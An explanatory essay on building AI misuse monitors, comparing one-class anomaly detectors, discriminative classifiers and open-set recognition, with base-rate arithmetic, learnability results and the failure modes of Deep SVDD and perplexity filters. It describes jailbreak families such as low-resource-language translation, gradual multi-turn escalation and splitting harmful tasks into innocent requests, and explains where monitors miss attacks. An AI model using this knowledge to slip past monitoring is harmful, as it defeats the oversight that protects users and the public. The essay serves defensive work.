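# Should AI misuse monitors model normal traffic or known attacks?

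## What a misuse monitor does and the three ways to build one

A misuse monitor scores an AI model's prompts, responses or actions and flags those that score above a threshold. AI companies run monitors alongside their models to catch people who want help with computer intrusion, biological weapons or other serious harm. Companies also train the models to refuse such requests, but determined users can get around the refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial cybersecurity requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A monitor gives companies another chance to catch requests that the model fails to refuse.

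The builder of a monitor must decide which examples to build it from. One option is to collect only normal traffic and flag whatever looks different. Another is to collect labelled examples of safe and unsafe use and train a classifier to separate them. The builder can also give that classifier an extra outcome, "unknown", for requests that fit none of its classes. The decision matters most when a request resembles none of the examples, which may mean a new kind of attack or a new kind of customer.

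### What a monitor reads and what follows a flag

The simplest input for a monitor is the user's prompt, which lets it stop a request before the model runs. The prompt does not show whether the model would have refused, however. The response does, but only once the model has begun to write. Agents, which are models that run commands and use software tools on their own, also leave a record of their actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning, its actions, and the conversation. That monitor is meant to catch agents that exceed their instructions, but a misuse monitor can use the same record.

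Monitors can also read the model's representation of a text, which is a list of numbers, called activations, that the model computes as it processes the text. A small classifier that reads activations is called a probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost, whereas a probe reuses activations the first model has already computed. This work informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on Gemini, its main language model.

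*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that Beam takes in or produces. Running it on one additional graphics processor slowed Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. The team then replayed attacks on Beam from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. If every attack that the probe flagged before the end of the response counts as blocked, the estimated share of successful attacks fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. Live attackers would probably do somewhat better, because they could adjust to the probe, which is impossible in a replay.

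What happens after a flag varies. In OpenAI's system for high-risk uses, a flag from the activation classifiers pauses the response while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, and the response then stops or resumes. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder step, adding instructions to the model's system prompt to steer the reply. Repeated flags can also lead to action against the account. OpenAI may send an account to deeper automated review, and in some cases to a human reviewer, and may then restrict, suspend or ban it.

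Account action is common. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024, with about 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals. Roughly 4% of appeals succeeded, but this is a poor guide to how many bans were mistaken, since most banned users never appealed. Mistakes happen at every stage. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

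### Jailbreaks and jailbreak families

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, formally describes the attacker as looking for the prompt P that maximises the probability that a judge will rate the model's response R as meeting a harmful goal G. When a monitor is present, the attack succeeds only if the monitor allows the prompt or the response through and the response still meets G.

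A jailbreak family is a group of prompts that use the same technique. In one family, the attacker translates the request into a language that the model's safety training covered thinly, such as Zulu. In another, the attacker starts a harmless conversation and gradually moves it towards the forbidden subject.

Attack families can differ so much in form that a detector for one is useless against another. Some early filters measured how improbable a prompt was as ordinary text. Wang and colleagues note that this works only against attacks in which a search algorithm has produced an unreadable string of characters. An attack carried out gradually through a well-written conversation contains no such string. So in this field, "new attack" usually means a new family, and a rewording of an old attack is a much easier test. Not all misuse involves a jailbreak. Some people ask for something harmful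 in plain words, or split a harmful job into requests that each look innocent.

### Three ways to build one

Suppose a software company has offered a coding assistant for a year, and nearly all of its traffic is bug fixes, tests and questions about web design. Then a few accounts begin uploading firmware (the software built into a device) from heating controllers and asking the assistant to list every command the controllers accept over a network. The company has never received such requests. They may come from a new customer that services heating systems, or from people who intend to break into them.

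A **one-class model** is a detector fitted only to normal examples, and it flags whatever lies far from them. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) explains that people usually use this approach because labelled anomalies often do not exist, and those that do exist seldom cover all the ways something can be abnormal. In the example, a one-class model would probably flag the firmware requests on the first day, whoever had sent them. The review distinguishes an anomaly, which comes from some process other than the normal one, from a novelty, which comes from a new region of normal behaviour as that behaviour changes. If cats are the normal class, a dog is an anomaly and a new breed of cat is a novelty. The methods for detecting them are essentially the same, so an intruder and a new customer can set off the same alarm. A recent monitor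 of this type is FrameShield, from *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), which looks for jailbreaks by comparing the framing of a prompt with a reference set of benign prompts.

A **discriminative classifier** learns to separate safe from unsafe examples by training on labelled examples of both. Most probes are discriminative classifiers, and so are guard models, which are language models trained to label conversations safe or unsafe. How such a classifier scores the firmware requests depends on which labelled examples they resemble. The requests pass if they look like debugging, but the classifier may flag them if its unsafe examples included attacks on industrial equipment. In both cases it outputs a harm score, which doesn't show whether a request is of a new kind.

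The main strength of this approach is that it can learn distinctions that have little to do with how unusual a request is. Kramár and colleagues studied cybersecurity partly because harmful prompts there closely resemble valuable defensive requests and, to some extent, ordinary coding requests. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on more than a million labelled chunks of agent activity. Each chunk covered a single request, action or explanation, so that a harmful request and the harmless refusal after it could carry different labels. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in its test, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text.

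**Open-set recognition** sorts inputs into known classes or "none of these". The coding company might define classes for bug fixing, testing, malware and password theft. The firmware requests would ideally fall into none of them. The company could hold unknown requests for review, or let them through and keep a record, depending on how many there are. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) applies a related idea to streams of attacks. Its detector tests whether the current stretch of traffic still comes from at least one known source of jailbreaks. If it does not, the operator can escalate, register a new source or recalibrate. The detector does not label individual prompts as harmful, but a separate filter can still do that.

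Companies can combine these approaches. Anthropic runs classifiers for specific kinds of harm, and its investigators compare signs of abuse, such as a sudden spike in an account's activity, with typical use.

### The same choice in network security

People who defend computer networks have faced this choice for about forty years. *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (Dorothy Denning, 1987) proposed building a statistical profile of each user's normal behavior and reporting departures from it. The hypothesis was that break-ins involve abnormal use, such as a burst of failed passwords or a login at a strange hour. The alternative is to search for signatures, which are patterns that identify known attacks.

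*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) compares anomaly detection with signatures. Anomaly detection could catch novel attacks, but an attacker may gradually train the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal. Signatures catch known attacks promptly but have difficulty with unknown ones and need frequent updates. Researchers suggested as early as 1988 that a complete system should use both.

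In practice, operators mostly used signatures. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators seldom deployed anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite a large body of research on them. One reason they gave was that machine learning is better at recognising activity similar to its training examples than at finding new kinds of activity. They also noted that each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a single missed attack can do great damage. Normal network traffic varies enormously, even over short periods. An alarm that only flags traffic as unusual leaves the operator to work out whether anything bad has happened. Researchers also had few realistic public datasets for testing their detectors.

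Most of this applies to AI misuse, with two differences. Unlike a signature, which matches a fixed pattern, a trained classifier can generalise to some attacks that differ from its examples, so the discriminative approach is stronger here than signatures were. A reviewer or a second language model can also read a flagged prompt and judge it, so flagging a prompt only as unusual is more useful than the same flag was to a network analyst with a page of traffic records.

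### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Every monitor discussed here gives each item a score, which is higher the more suspicious the item looks, and flags the item if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate use. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it flags. Builders usually set the threshold using a calibration set of legitimate examples. For a false positive rate of 1%, they pick the score that 1% of those examples exceed.

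Researchers often use AUROC to compare monitors without fixing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random legitimate item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A stricter measure is FPR@95, the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of attacks.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be unusable. Suppose that 2% of legitimate requests score above every attack and the other 98% score below every attack. The AUROC is 0.98, yet any threshold low enough to catch a single attack also flags at least 20,000 of every million legitimate requests. This concern is current. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), on how to evaluate jailbreak detectors for deployment, cites Axelsson as well as Sommer and Paxson.

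### Why most flags are wrong when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of which are attacks, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are right, which is fewer than 1 in 100. People tend to expect a far better result from a monitor with these error rates because they overlook how rare attacks are, a mistake that statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson brought the point to intrusion detection, using Bayes' theorem. With I for an intrusion and A for an alarm, the probability that an alarm is right is

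P(I|A) = P(I)·P(A|I) / [P(I)·P(A|I) + P(not I)·P(A|not I)].

When intrusions are rare, P(not I) is close to 1, so the false positive rate makes up most of the sum. In the example above, perfect recall would raise the share of correct flags from 0.9% to only 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01%, with recall still at 90%, would raise it to 47%.

Axelsson's example was a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are right. Axelsson expected staff would soon learn to ignore such alarms, and cited studies of power stations and factories which suggest that operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false.

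Alfano and colleagues allowed their probe to flag up to 5% of benign traces (a trace is the full record of an agent's session). At that rate, a million ordinary sessions would produce up to 50,000 false alarms. The rate on everyday traffic is presumably lower, because the benign traces were deliberately difficult.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the flag triggers. A monitor whose flags are right one time in a hundred is a poor basis for banning accounts, but may be a good way to select requests for a closer look that takes more resources. If a second check in the example above kept 90% of the true alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, 81 true and about 100 false alarms would remain, so nearly half of the flags would be right. This calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, but two classifiers trained on the same labelled attacks may well miss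 the same new one.

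## What each approach predicts about an attack it has never seen

No builder has examples of a jailbreak family that hasn't been invented yet, so every approach depends on an assumption about what new attacks will look like, even if the builder never states it. We can identify these assumptions by starting with the best monitor anyone could build with complete knowledge of both normal use and attacks.

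### The best possible detector

A monitor represents each request as a point x. Let p(x) be the density of normal use at x, which describes how heavily normal requests cluster around that point, and let q(x) be the density of attacks. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, at any given false positive rate, the detector that catches the most attacks flags x when

q(x) / p(x) > t,

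where t is the threshold that produces the chosen false positive rate. Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio.

When a monitor can flag only a fixed share of normal requests, the number of attacks it catches depends on which requests it flags first. In a hypothetical example, the limit is 0.5% of normal requests. Requests to decode a string make up 0.5% of normal use and 10% of attacks, while requests to play an AI without rules make up 0.1% of normal use and 20% of attacks. Flagging every decoding request reaches the limit and catches 10% of attacks. Flagging the role-play requests first catches 20% and leaves room to flag four-fifths of the decoding requests, which brings the total to 28%.

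Under this rule, a rare request gets a low score if it is even rarer among attacks than in normal use.

A builder with examples of both normal traffic and attacks can estimate the likelihood ratio without estimating either density. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke et al., 2022) shows that an ideal classifier trained on two groups of examples ranks points in the same order as the likelihood ratio, whatever the proportions of the two groups. AUROC and FPR@95 depend only on that order, so the classifier does as well as the ratio on both measures. The result holds only if attacks in deployment come from the same distribution as those in training.

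*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that read both images and text. One detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the centre of a data cloud in units of the cloud's spread in each direction. It takes the distance from a prompt to the nearest cluster of benign examples and subtracts the distance to the nearest cluster of malicious ones. A high score means the prompt is closer to the malicious examples, and the score approximates the logarithm of q(x)/p(x). A second version makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters and compares the distances to the 50th nearest example of each kind. Both versions estimate q from known attacks, so neither establishes what q should be for an unknown attack.

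### What each approach puts in place of q

**A one-class model treats q as uniform.** If attacks are equally likely everywhere in the representation, q(x) is constant and the ratio is large wherever p(x) is small, so the best detector flags whatever is rare in normal use. Ruff and colleagues call the uniform distribution a default, uninformative assumption about anomalies, and note that several standard methods make it implicitly.

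Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, make the assumption explicit. They measure the density of normal data, h(x), relative to a reference distribution μ, and call x anomalous when h(x) is at or below a level ρ. They then prove that finding the anomalous region is equivalent to a classification problem. One class consists of normal examples, with weight 1/(1+ρ), and the other of artificial points drawn from μ, with weight ρ/(1+ρ). The ideal classifier gives x the following probability of being normal:

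P(normal | x) = h(x) / (h(x) + ρ).

This exceeds one half exactly when h(x) is greater than ρ. A one-class model is therefore equivalent to a classifier trained to separate normal traffic from artificial attacks, which most methods generate as evenly spread points.

Evenly scattered points may be poor substitutes for real attacks. Bitterwolf and colleagues doubt that learning to tell photographs from random noise helps much in detecting photographs of unfamiliar objects. Text has the same problem, since a random point in a model's representation probably doesn't correspond to anything a person would write.

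Steinwart and colleagues also tested their method on a computer's outgoing network traffic, recorded over 16 months and summarised in 12 features. It separated normal traffic from uniform points better than a standard one-class method did. But the test contained no labelled intrusions, and they warn that a detector can do very well on the artificial task and poorly on the real one. To find a hidden class such as intrusions, the builder has to guess μ, and a bad guess limits how well the detector can perform, however much normal data it has.

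**A discriminative classifier treats q as the density of known attacks.** This is the right choice if new attacks resemble old ones in the representation. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can fail if they don't. In its example, a test for illness uses blood pressure, and all the known patients have high blood pressure. Very low blood pressure is rare among healthy people but even rarer among the known patients, so the ratio favours "healthy" and the test misses a new patient with dangerously low blood pressure.

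The same property can be an advantage, because a new customer's requests may also lie far from both normal use and known attacks, and the classifier lets them through. If the representation captures something that most attacks have in common, such as a request for working malware, an attack with a new form can still fall close to known ones.

**Open-set recognition can be read as a mixture of the two.** Lau and colleagues write the density of anomalies as

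q(x) = s · k(x) + (1 − s) · u(x),

where k is the density of known anomalies, u is uniform and s lies between 0 and 1. Setting s to 0 gives the one-class model and setting it to 1 gives the classifier. For any value in between, q(x) cannot fall to zero, so a point far from all normal data gets a high ratio even if no known attack is nearby. To put this into practice, they add uniformly scattered artificial anomalies to the labelled ones before training an ordinary classifier.

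The artificial points also make the classifier easier to learn. If normal data and known anomalies touch without overlapping, the ideal output jumps from one class to the other at the border, which a continuous function cannot approximate closely. Under the conditions Lau and colleagues set out, adding uniform points removes the jump. Their method improved detection on five real-world datasets, but uniform points become very sparse in a representation with thousands of dimensions.

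The mixture is a simplification, since an open-set monitor can report "known attack" and "unknown" separately. Many open-set methods limit open-space risk, which is the risk of giving a known label to something far from every training example. But an "unknown" class does not by itself provide information about new attacks. Bitterwolf and colleagues analysed classifiers that learn such a class from stand-in examples. If the score is the probability of that class, the ideal classifier ranks inputs exactly as one trained only to separate normal examples from the stand-ins would. The choice of stand-ins therefore matters more than the extra label.

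### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose normal use follows a standard Gaussian distribution, a round cloud centred at (0,0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Known attacks form a cloud of the same shape centred at (4,1). Both detectors have a false positive rate of 1%.

The density of normal use depends only on distance from the origin, so the one-class model flags points far from it. The share of normal points beyond a distance r is exp(−r²/2), which equals 1% at r = √(2 ln 100), or about 3.03.

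For the classifier, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is half the squared distance to the normal centre minus half the squared distance to the attack centre. With x and y as the two coordinates, this comes to

log(q/p) = 4x + y − 8.5.

The classifier's boundary is therefore a straight line. Dividing 4x + y by √17 gives a score with a standard deviation of 1 on normal use. Since 1% of normal points score above 2.33, the classifier flags any point above that score.

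Now a new attack family appears at (0,4), again as a round cloud. Its average distance from the origin is well above 3.03, so the one-class model catches about 87% of it. Its average classifier score is 4/√17, or 0.97, which is 1.36 below the threshold, so the classifier flags only about 9% of it.

The table gives the results for this and other groups. The last column approximates the mixture by flagging a point if either detector does, with each set to a 0.5% false positive rate. The combined rate is slightly below 1% because both detectors flag some of the same normal points.

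| Group and centre | One-class | Classifier | Either, at 0.5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks (4,1) | 89% | 96% | 94% |
| New attack family (0,4) | 87% | 9% | 81% |
| New attack family (0,1) | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| New legitimate use (−4,0) | 87% | 0% | 81% |
| New legitimate use (4,0) | 87% | 94% | 91% |

The one-class model flags the attack at (0,4) and the legitimate use at (−4,0) equally often, because both are equally far from normal use. The classifier passes the legitimate use because it lies on the opposite side from the known attacks. When the legitimate use is at (4,0) instead, close to the known attacks, the classifier flags even more of it than the one-class model does. Each detector would flag an attack family at (4,0) exactly as often as legitimate use there, because it uses only position.

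Combining the detectors only slightly reduces detection of known attacks and catches most of the new family at (0,4), but it also brings back most of the false alarms at (−4,0). No setting of these detectors catches much of the family at (0,1), which overlaps heavily with normal use.

The one-class model would do worse if the representation had more dimensions that carried only random variation. With 98 such dimensions added to the original two, even normal points would lie at widely varying distances from the centre. At the same 1% false positive rate, the model would catch only about 11% of a family that had moved 4 units from the centre. The ideal classifier ignores the extra dimensions and still catches 96% of known attacks, though a real one would need enough labelled examples to learn to ignore them. A one-class monitor therefore depends heavily on a representation in which misuse stands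 out from ordinary variation.

### Why "unusual" depends on the representation

Assuming that q is uniform is not a neutral choice, because a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is usually not uniform in another. Suppose a monitor looks only at the length of a message, and lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 words. The density at 1 word is then about 147 times the density at 500 words, so the 500-word message looks far more unusual. If the builder uses the logarithm of the length instead, the density at 500 words is 3.4 times the density at 1 word, so the 1-word message looks more unusual, even though the messages and their frequencies are the same.

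The reason is that density measures how much probability falls into each unit of space, and a change of coordinates stretches some regions and squeezes others. For an invertible change f of a single coordinate, the new density is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

With more coordinates, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant takes the place of f′(x) and measures the local change in volume.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, under mild conditions, an invertible change of coordinates can give every point almost any density. One such change makes the distribution of normal data uniform, so that no point looks more unusual than any other. In two or more dimensions, another can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So a detector with a perfect model of normal use, fitted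 to unlimited data, can still flag the wrong points.

They also construct an image in which about one pixel in a thousand is white and almost all the others are close to black. A person would pick out the white pixels, but a density-based method would flag a particular dark grey instead. The white pixels have the same density as the black ones because they share a tiny range of colours, while the black ones spread over a range a thousand times larger. A monitor could similarly treat an attack as normal if its supposedly normal traffic contained many near-identical copies of that attack, because the copies would be rare overall but densely clustered.

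The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because a change of coordinates divides p and q by the same factor, which cancels. However, the builder then has to specify q, and Le Lan and Dinh conclude that anomaly detection needs an explicit assumption of this kind.

Their proofs rule out a guarantee, but a one-class monitor can still work well with a suitable representation. Hua and colleagues fitted simple one-class detectors to the same 414 benign examples in two representations, one from a middle layer of LLaVA, the model they wanted to protect, and one from FLAVA, a general-purpose model for images and text. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 0.994 for LLaVA and 0.977 for FLAVA. With distance to the nearest neighbours, it was 0.964 for LLaVA and 0.887 for FLAVA. The test was fairly easy, since the benign test examples came from the same dataset as the training examples, but the choice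 of representation made a clear difference.

Mahalanobis distance removes one source of arbitrariness because it stays the same when the axes are rotated or rescaled. However, it can change under the non-linear transformations between one layer of a neural network and the next.

### When anyone can learn to detect the unknown

Researchers have studied whether enough normal examples can make up for having no examples of new attacks. They treat this as a question about out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means detecting inputs that do not come from the distribution behind the training data. They call detection learnable if some training method gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error, counting both false alarms and misses, as the number of normal examples grows. The method must do this for every combination of normal and OOD data that might arise.

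Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that this is impossible without restrictions on the distributions. Their argument uses a condition that any learnable problem must meet. Let F(h) be the false alarm rate of detector h, M(h) its miss rate and α the share of OOD inputs. The condition is that, for every α,

min [(1 − α)F(h) + αM(h)] = (1 − α) min F(h) + α min M(h),

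where each minimum runs over the available detectors. A detector that flags nothing has no false alarms, and one that flags everything has no misses, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is zero only if a single detector makes neither kind of error. If normal and OOD data overlap, no such detector exists. The best compromise then depends on where the OOD data lie and how common they are, and normal examples reveal neither.

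Misuse monitors face overlap of this kind, since a heating-repair company and an intruder could send the coding assistant exactly the same firmware request.

Even without overlap, the problem can remain unlearnable. Detectors built from ordinary fully connected neural networks can learn in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Prompts of limited length meet that condition, but there are far too many for any training set to cover. The longer *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar limits for AUROC, so ranking inputs without choosing a threshold does not solve the problem.

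Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result and then look for assumptions that make learning possible. They allow any detector and distinguish two standards. The weaker standard lets the number of examples needed depend on the distributions, while the stronger requires one number that works for all of them and that the builder can know in advance. The table shows their results, where "bounded" means that the normal region fits within a known diameter.

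| What the builder can assume | Weaker standard | Stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and OOD regions do not overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A gap of at least a known size separates them | Learnable | Learnable if bounded |
| No overlap, and the density of either group changes smoothly, within a known limit | Learnable | Learnable if bounded |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex (without dents or holes) | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable |
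| No overlap, a convex normal region, and normal data with a density | Learnable | Not learnable, even if bounded |

If there is a gap between the normal region and OOD inputs, so that OOD inputs always lie more than a distance τ from the region, the monitor can accept a request when it is within τ of some normal example and flag everything else. This rule never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill in the normal region. Without a gap, an OOD input might lie between any two normal examples, however many the builder collects.

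Fang and colleagues give a different condition for a builder who can list finitely many possible normal distributions. If the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each listed distribution, a single detector can come close to both the fewest possible false alarms and the fewest possible misses on every kind of OOD data that might appear with it.

These conditions may hold approximately in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods do reasonably well because real data and common benchmarks have properties like these. For a misuse monitor, a gap is plausible when an attack contains unreadable strings of characters, but much less plausible when a harmful job is split into innocent-looking requests.

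All of these results assume that normal use stays the same after training. A new customer's requests come from outside the original distribution, so they are formally OOD and the ideal detector flags them. Neither more examples of last year's traffic nor a better one-class model fixes this. A discriminative classifier has stronger guarantees for known attacks because it has examples of them, but those guarantees do not extend to attacks from a different distribution.

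### What to expect in four cases

In the table below, "unusual" and "ordinary" refer to a request's position in the monitor's representation, which may not match a person's impression of the request. The predictions are tendencies and can fail if the representation changes. Hua and colleagues found some support for them. A one-class monitor flagged many harmless inputs of an unfamiliar kind, while their own detectors, which use known attacks, missed gradual multi-turn attacks until training included five to ten examples.

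| Case | One-class model | Discriminative classifier | Open-set recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new attack family that looks unusual | Flags most of it | Misses most of it, unless it falls on the same side as known attacks | Marks most of it as unknown |
| A new family that shares features with known attacks | Flags it if those features are rare in normal use | Flags most of it | Flags most of it, usually as a known attack |
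| A new family that looks ordinary | Misses most of it | Misses most of it | Misses most of it |
| New legitimate use | Flags it if it looks unusual, whatever its purpose | Passes it, unless it resembles known attacks | Marks it as unknown if it looks unusual, or as an attack if it resembles one |

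## Building a monitor from normal traffic alone

A builder who has only normal traffic needs a way to represent requests and a way to measure how far each one lies from normal use. Deep SVDD, a method from 2018, trains one neural network to provide both. Most recent monitors for text take the representation from an existing model and fit a much simpler distance measure to it.

### Deep SVDD: learning a sphere around normal data

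*Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) introduced Deep Support Vector Data Description, or Deep SVDD. A network φ turns each input x into a list of numbers, treated as a point in space. Training moves the points for normal examples towards a fixed centre c. A new input is suspicious if its point lands far from c.

The builder chooses c before this training starts, usually as the average of the network's outputs for the normal examples. The "soft-boundary" version of the method then learns a sphere around c with radius R by minimising

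R² + (1/νN) Σ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wₗ‖²,

where N is the number of examples and Wₗ holds the weights of layer l. The R² term favours a small sphere. The middle term adds a penalty for each example outside it, and the last term keeps the weights small, with λ setting how strongly.

The number ν, between 0 and 1, controls how many training examples stay outside the sphere. If R² grows by a small amount δ, the first term rises by δ, while the penalty falls by δ/(νN) for each example outside. These changes balance when νN examples are outside, so the sphere stops growing at about that point. With 10,000 examples and ν = 0.05, about 500 end up outside. A builder can therefore treat ν as an approximate false positive rate on the training data, though the rate on new traffic may be higher.

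When nearly all the training data are normal, a simpler "one-class" objective drops the radius and pulls in every example:

(1/N) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wₗ‖².

*One-Class Classification* (2021), a survey, describes having only normal data to train on as the typical situation for one-class methods. The soft-boundary and one-class versions both use the squared distance ‖φ(x) − c‖² between an input's features φ(x) and a center c as the anomaly score. The soft-boundary version compares this score with the squared radius R², while the one-class version needs a threshold from a calibration set.

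Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues tested the method on images by treating each of ten classes in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the one-class version averaged an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with about 0.91 for a one-class SVM, an older method that draws a boundary around normal examples without training a network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, both averaged about 0.65. Learning a representation from normal examples alone helped with simple, uniform images but hardly at all with varied ones, and user prompts are more like the varied images.

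*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) extends Deep SVDD to use some labelled anomalies.

### How the sphere can collapse

Deep SVDD trains a network to place normal examples close to a center point, c, but nothing in its objective keeps other inputs away from c. A network can therefore do very well in training by mapping every input to c. Every distance is then zero, so an attack gets the same score as a normal request. Researchers call this hypersphere collapse.

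Setting all the weights to zero is the simplest way to get there. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) points out that such a network maps every input to one constant, c₀. If the builder has chosen c = c₀, the distance term and the weight penalty are both zero, so the network has reached the lowest possible loss without learning anything. Letting training adjust c doesn't prevent this, because training could move c to c₀.

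A network with a single weight shows what else can go wrong. Let φ(x) = wx, let the normal inputs be 1, 2 and 3, and start from w = 1, which puts c at 2. Ignoring the weight penalty, the best weight is 6/7, which leaves an average squared distance of 0.57. An input of 10 then lands at 8.57 and gets a score of about 43, so the detector works. Each of these changes breaks it:

- **The centre moves to 0.** Setting w = 0 gives zero loss.
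- **The network gains a bias term**, a constant b added to the output. Setting w = 0 and b = 2 maps every input to 2.
- **The network gains an activation function that levels off**, such as tanh, which approaches 1 for large inputs. With φ(x) = 2·tanh(wx) and a very large w, every positive input maps to almost exactly 2.

In all three cases the input of 10 scores zero or nearly zero. Deep SVDD networks therefore leave out bias terms and avoid activations that level off at a non-zero value. They can use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) gives the opposite rule, requiring bounded activations, but the tanh example shows that a bounded activation can cause the problem.

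These limits remove the easiest routes to collapse, but a flexible network may still map its training examples very close to c. The review by Ruff and colleagues describes preventing collapse as a recurring question. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes two additions to training that allow bias terms and bounded activations again. One injects noise using a standard classification loss. The other penalises the network when its outputs within a training batch vary too little. This penalty keeps the outputs spread out, but it does not determine which differences between inputs they preserve.

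A sphere can also fit badly without collapsing. Training pulls normal points towards c but does not make them fill the sphere, and *Restricted Generative Projection* shows an example with a large empty region inside. An attack that landed there would pass as normal. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as the method's first weakness. It also notes that c and R are set by rules of thumb instead of being optimised with the network, and its illustration shows a sphere clearly different from the correct one. Finally, it criticises the method for giving no reason for its decisions, which would be a practical problem for a reviewer deciding whether a flagged customer is an intruder.

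Misuse can also be hard to separate from normal traffic because a request for help stealing passwords uses much of the same vocabulary as a request for help testing a password form. A network trained only to represent normal requests similarly may discard the difference, since its training objective doesn't require keeping it.

### Measuring distance in an existing representation

A large language model has already learned to distinguish many meanings, so a builder can measure distances in its existing representation. Leaving that representation unchanged makes collapse impossible.

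For the Mahalanobis distance, the builder runs a set of normal prompts through the model and saves one vector z for each, often the activations at the last token of the prompt in a middle layer. The average of these vectors is μ. Their covariance matrix Σ records how widely they vary in each direction and which numbers tend to rise and fall together. The score of a new prompt is

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)].

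Suppose normal prompts have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. A prompt 5 units from the centre along the first axis scores 0.5, while one 5 units away along the second scores 5.

Estimating Σ takes many examples. In a representation of 4,096 numbers, a common size, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With only 414 prompts the matrix has no inverse, because the prompts vary in at most 413 directions. A common remedy is to blend it with a simpler matrix that assumes equal spread in all directions:

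Σ̂ = (1 − a)Σ + a·(tr(Σ)/d)·I,

where d is the number of dimensions, tr(Σ)/d is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and a lies between 0 and 1.

The nearest-neighbour alternative scores a prompt by its distance to the k-th closest normal example. It suits traffic that forms separate groups, such as coding and cooking questions, where the average of all examples might lie in an empty region between the groups. But the monitor has to store the examples and search them for every request.

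The early filters that catch only unreadable strings measure a prompt's perplexity. Jain and colleagues, and separately Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas, studied them in 2023. Perplexity is

exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)],

where n is the number of tokens and p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. Gibberish scores high because each token is hard to predict, but a fluent jailbreak does not. The filters survive mainly as a baseline or as one signal among several, while newer one-class monitors use representations that capture more of a prompt's meaning.

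### Trust the Typical

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious recent case for modelling only normal use. Its system, T3, starts with about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections of chatbot instructions and conversations. Three existing embedding models each turn every prompt into a vector.

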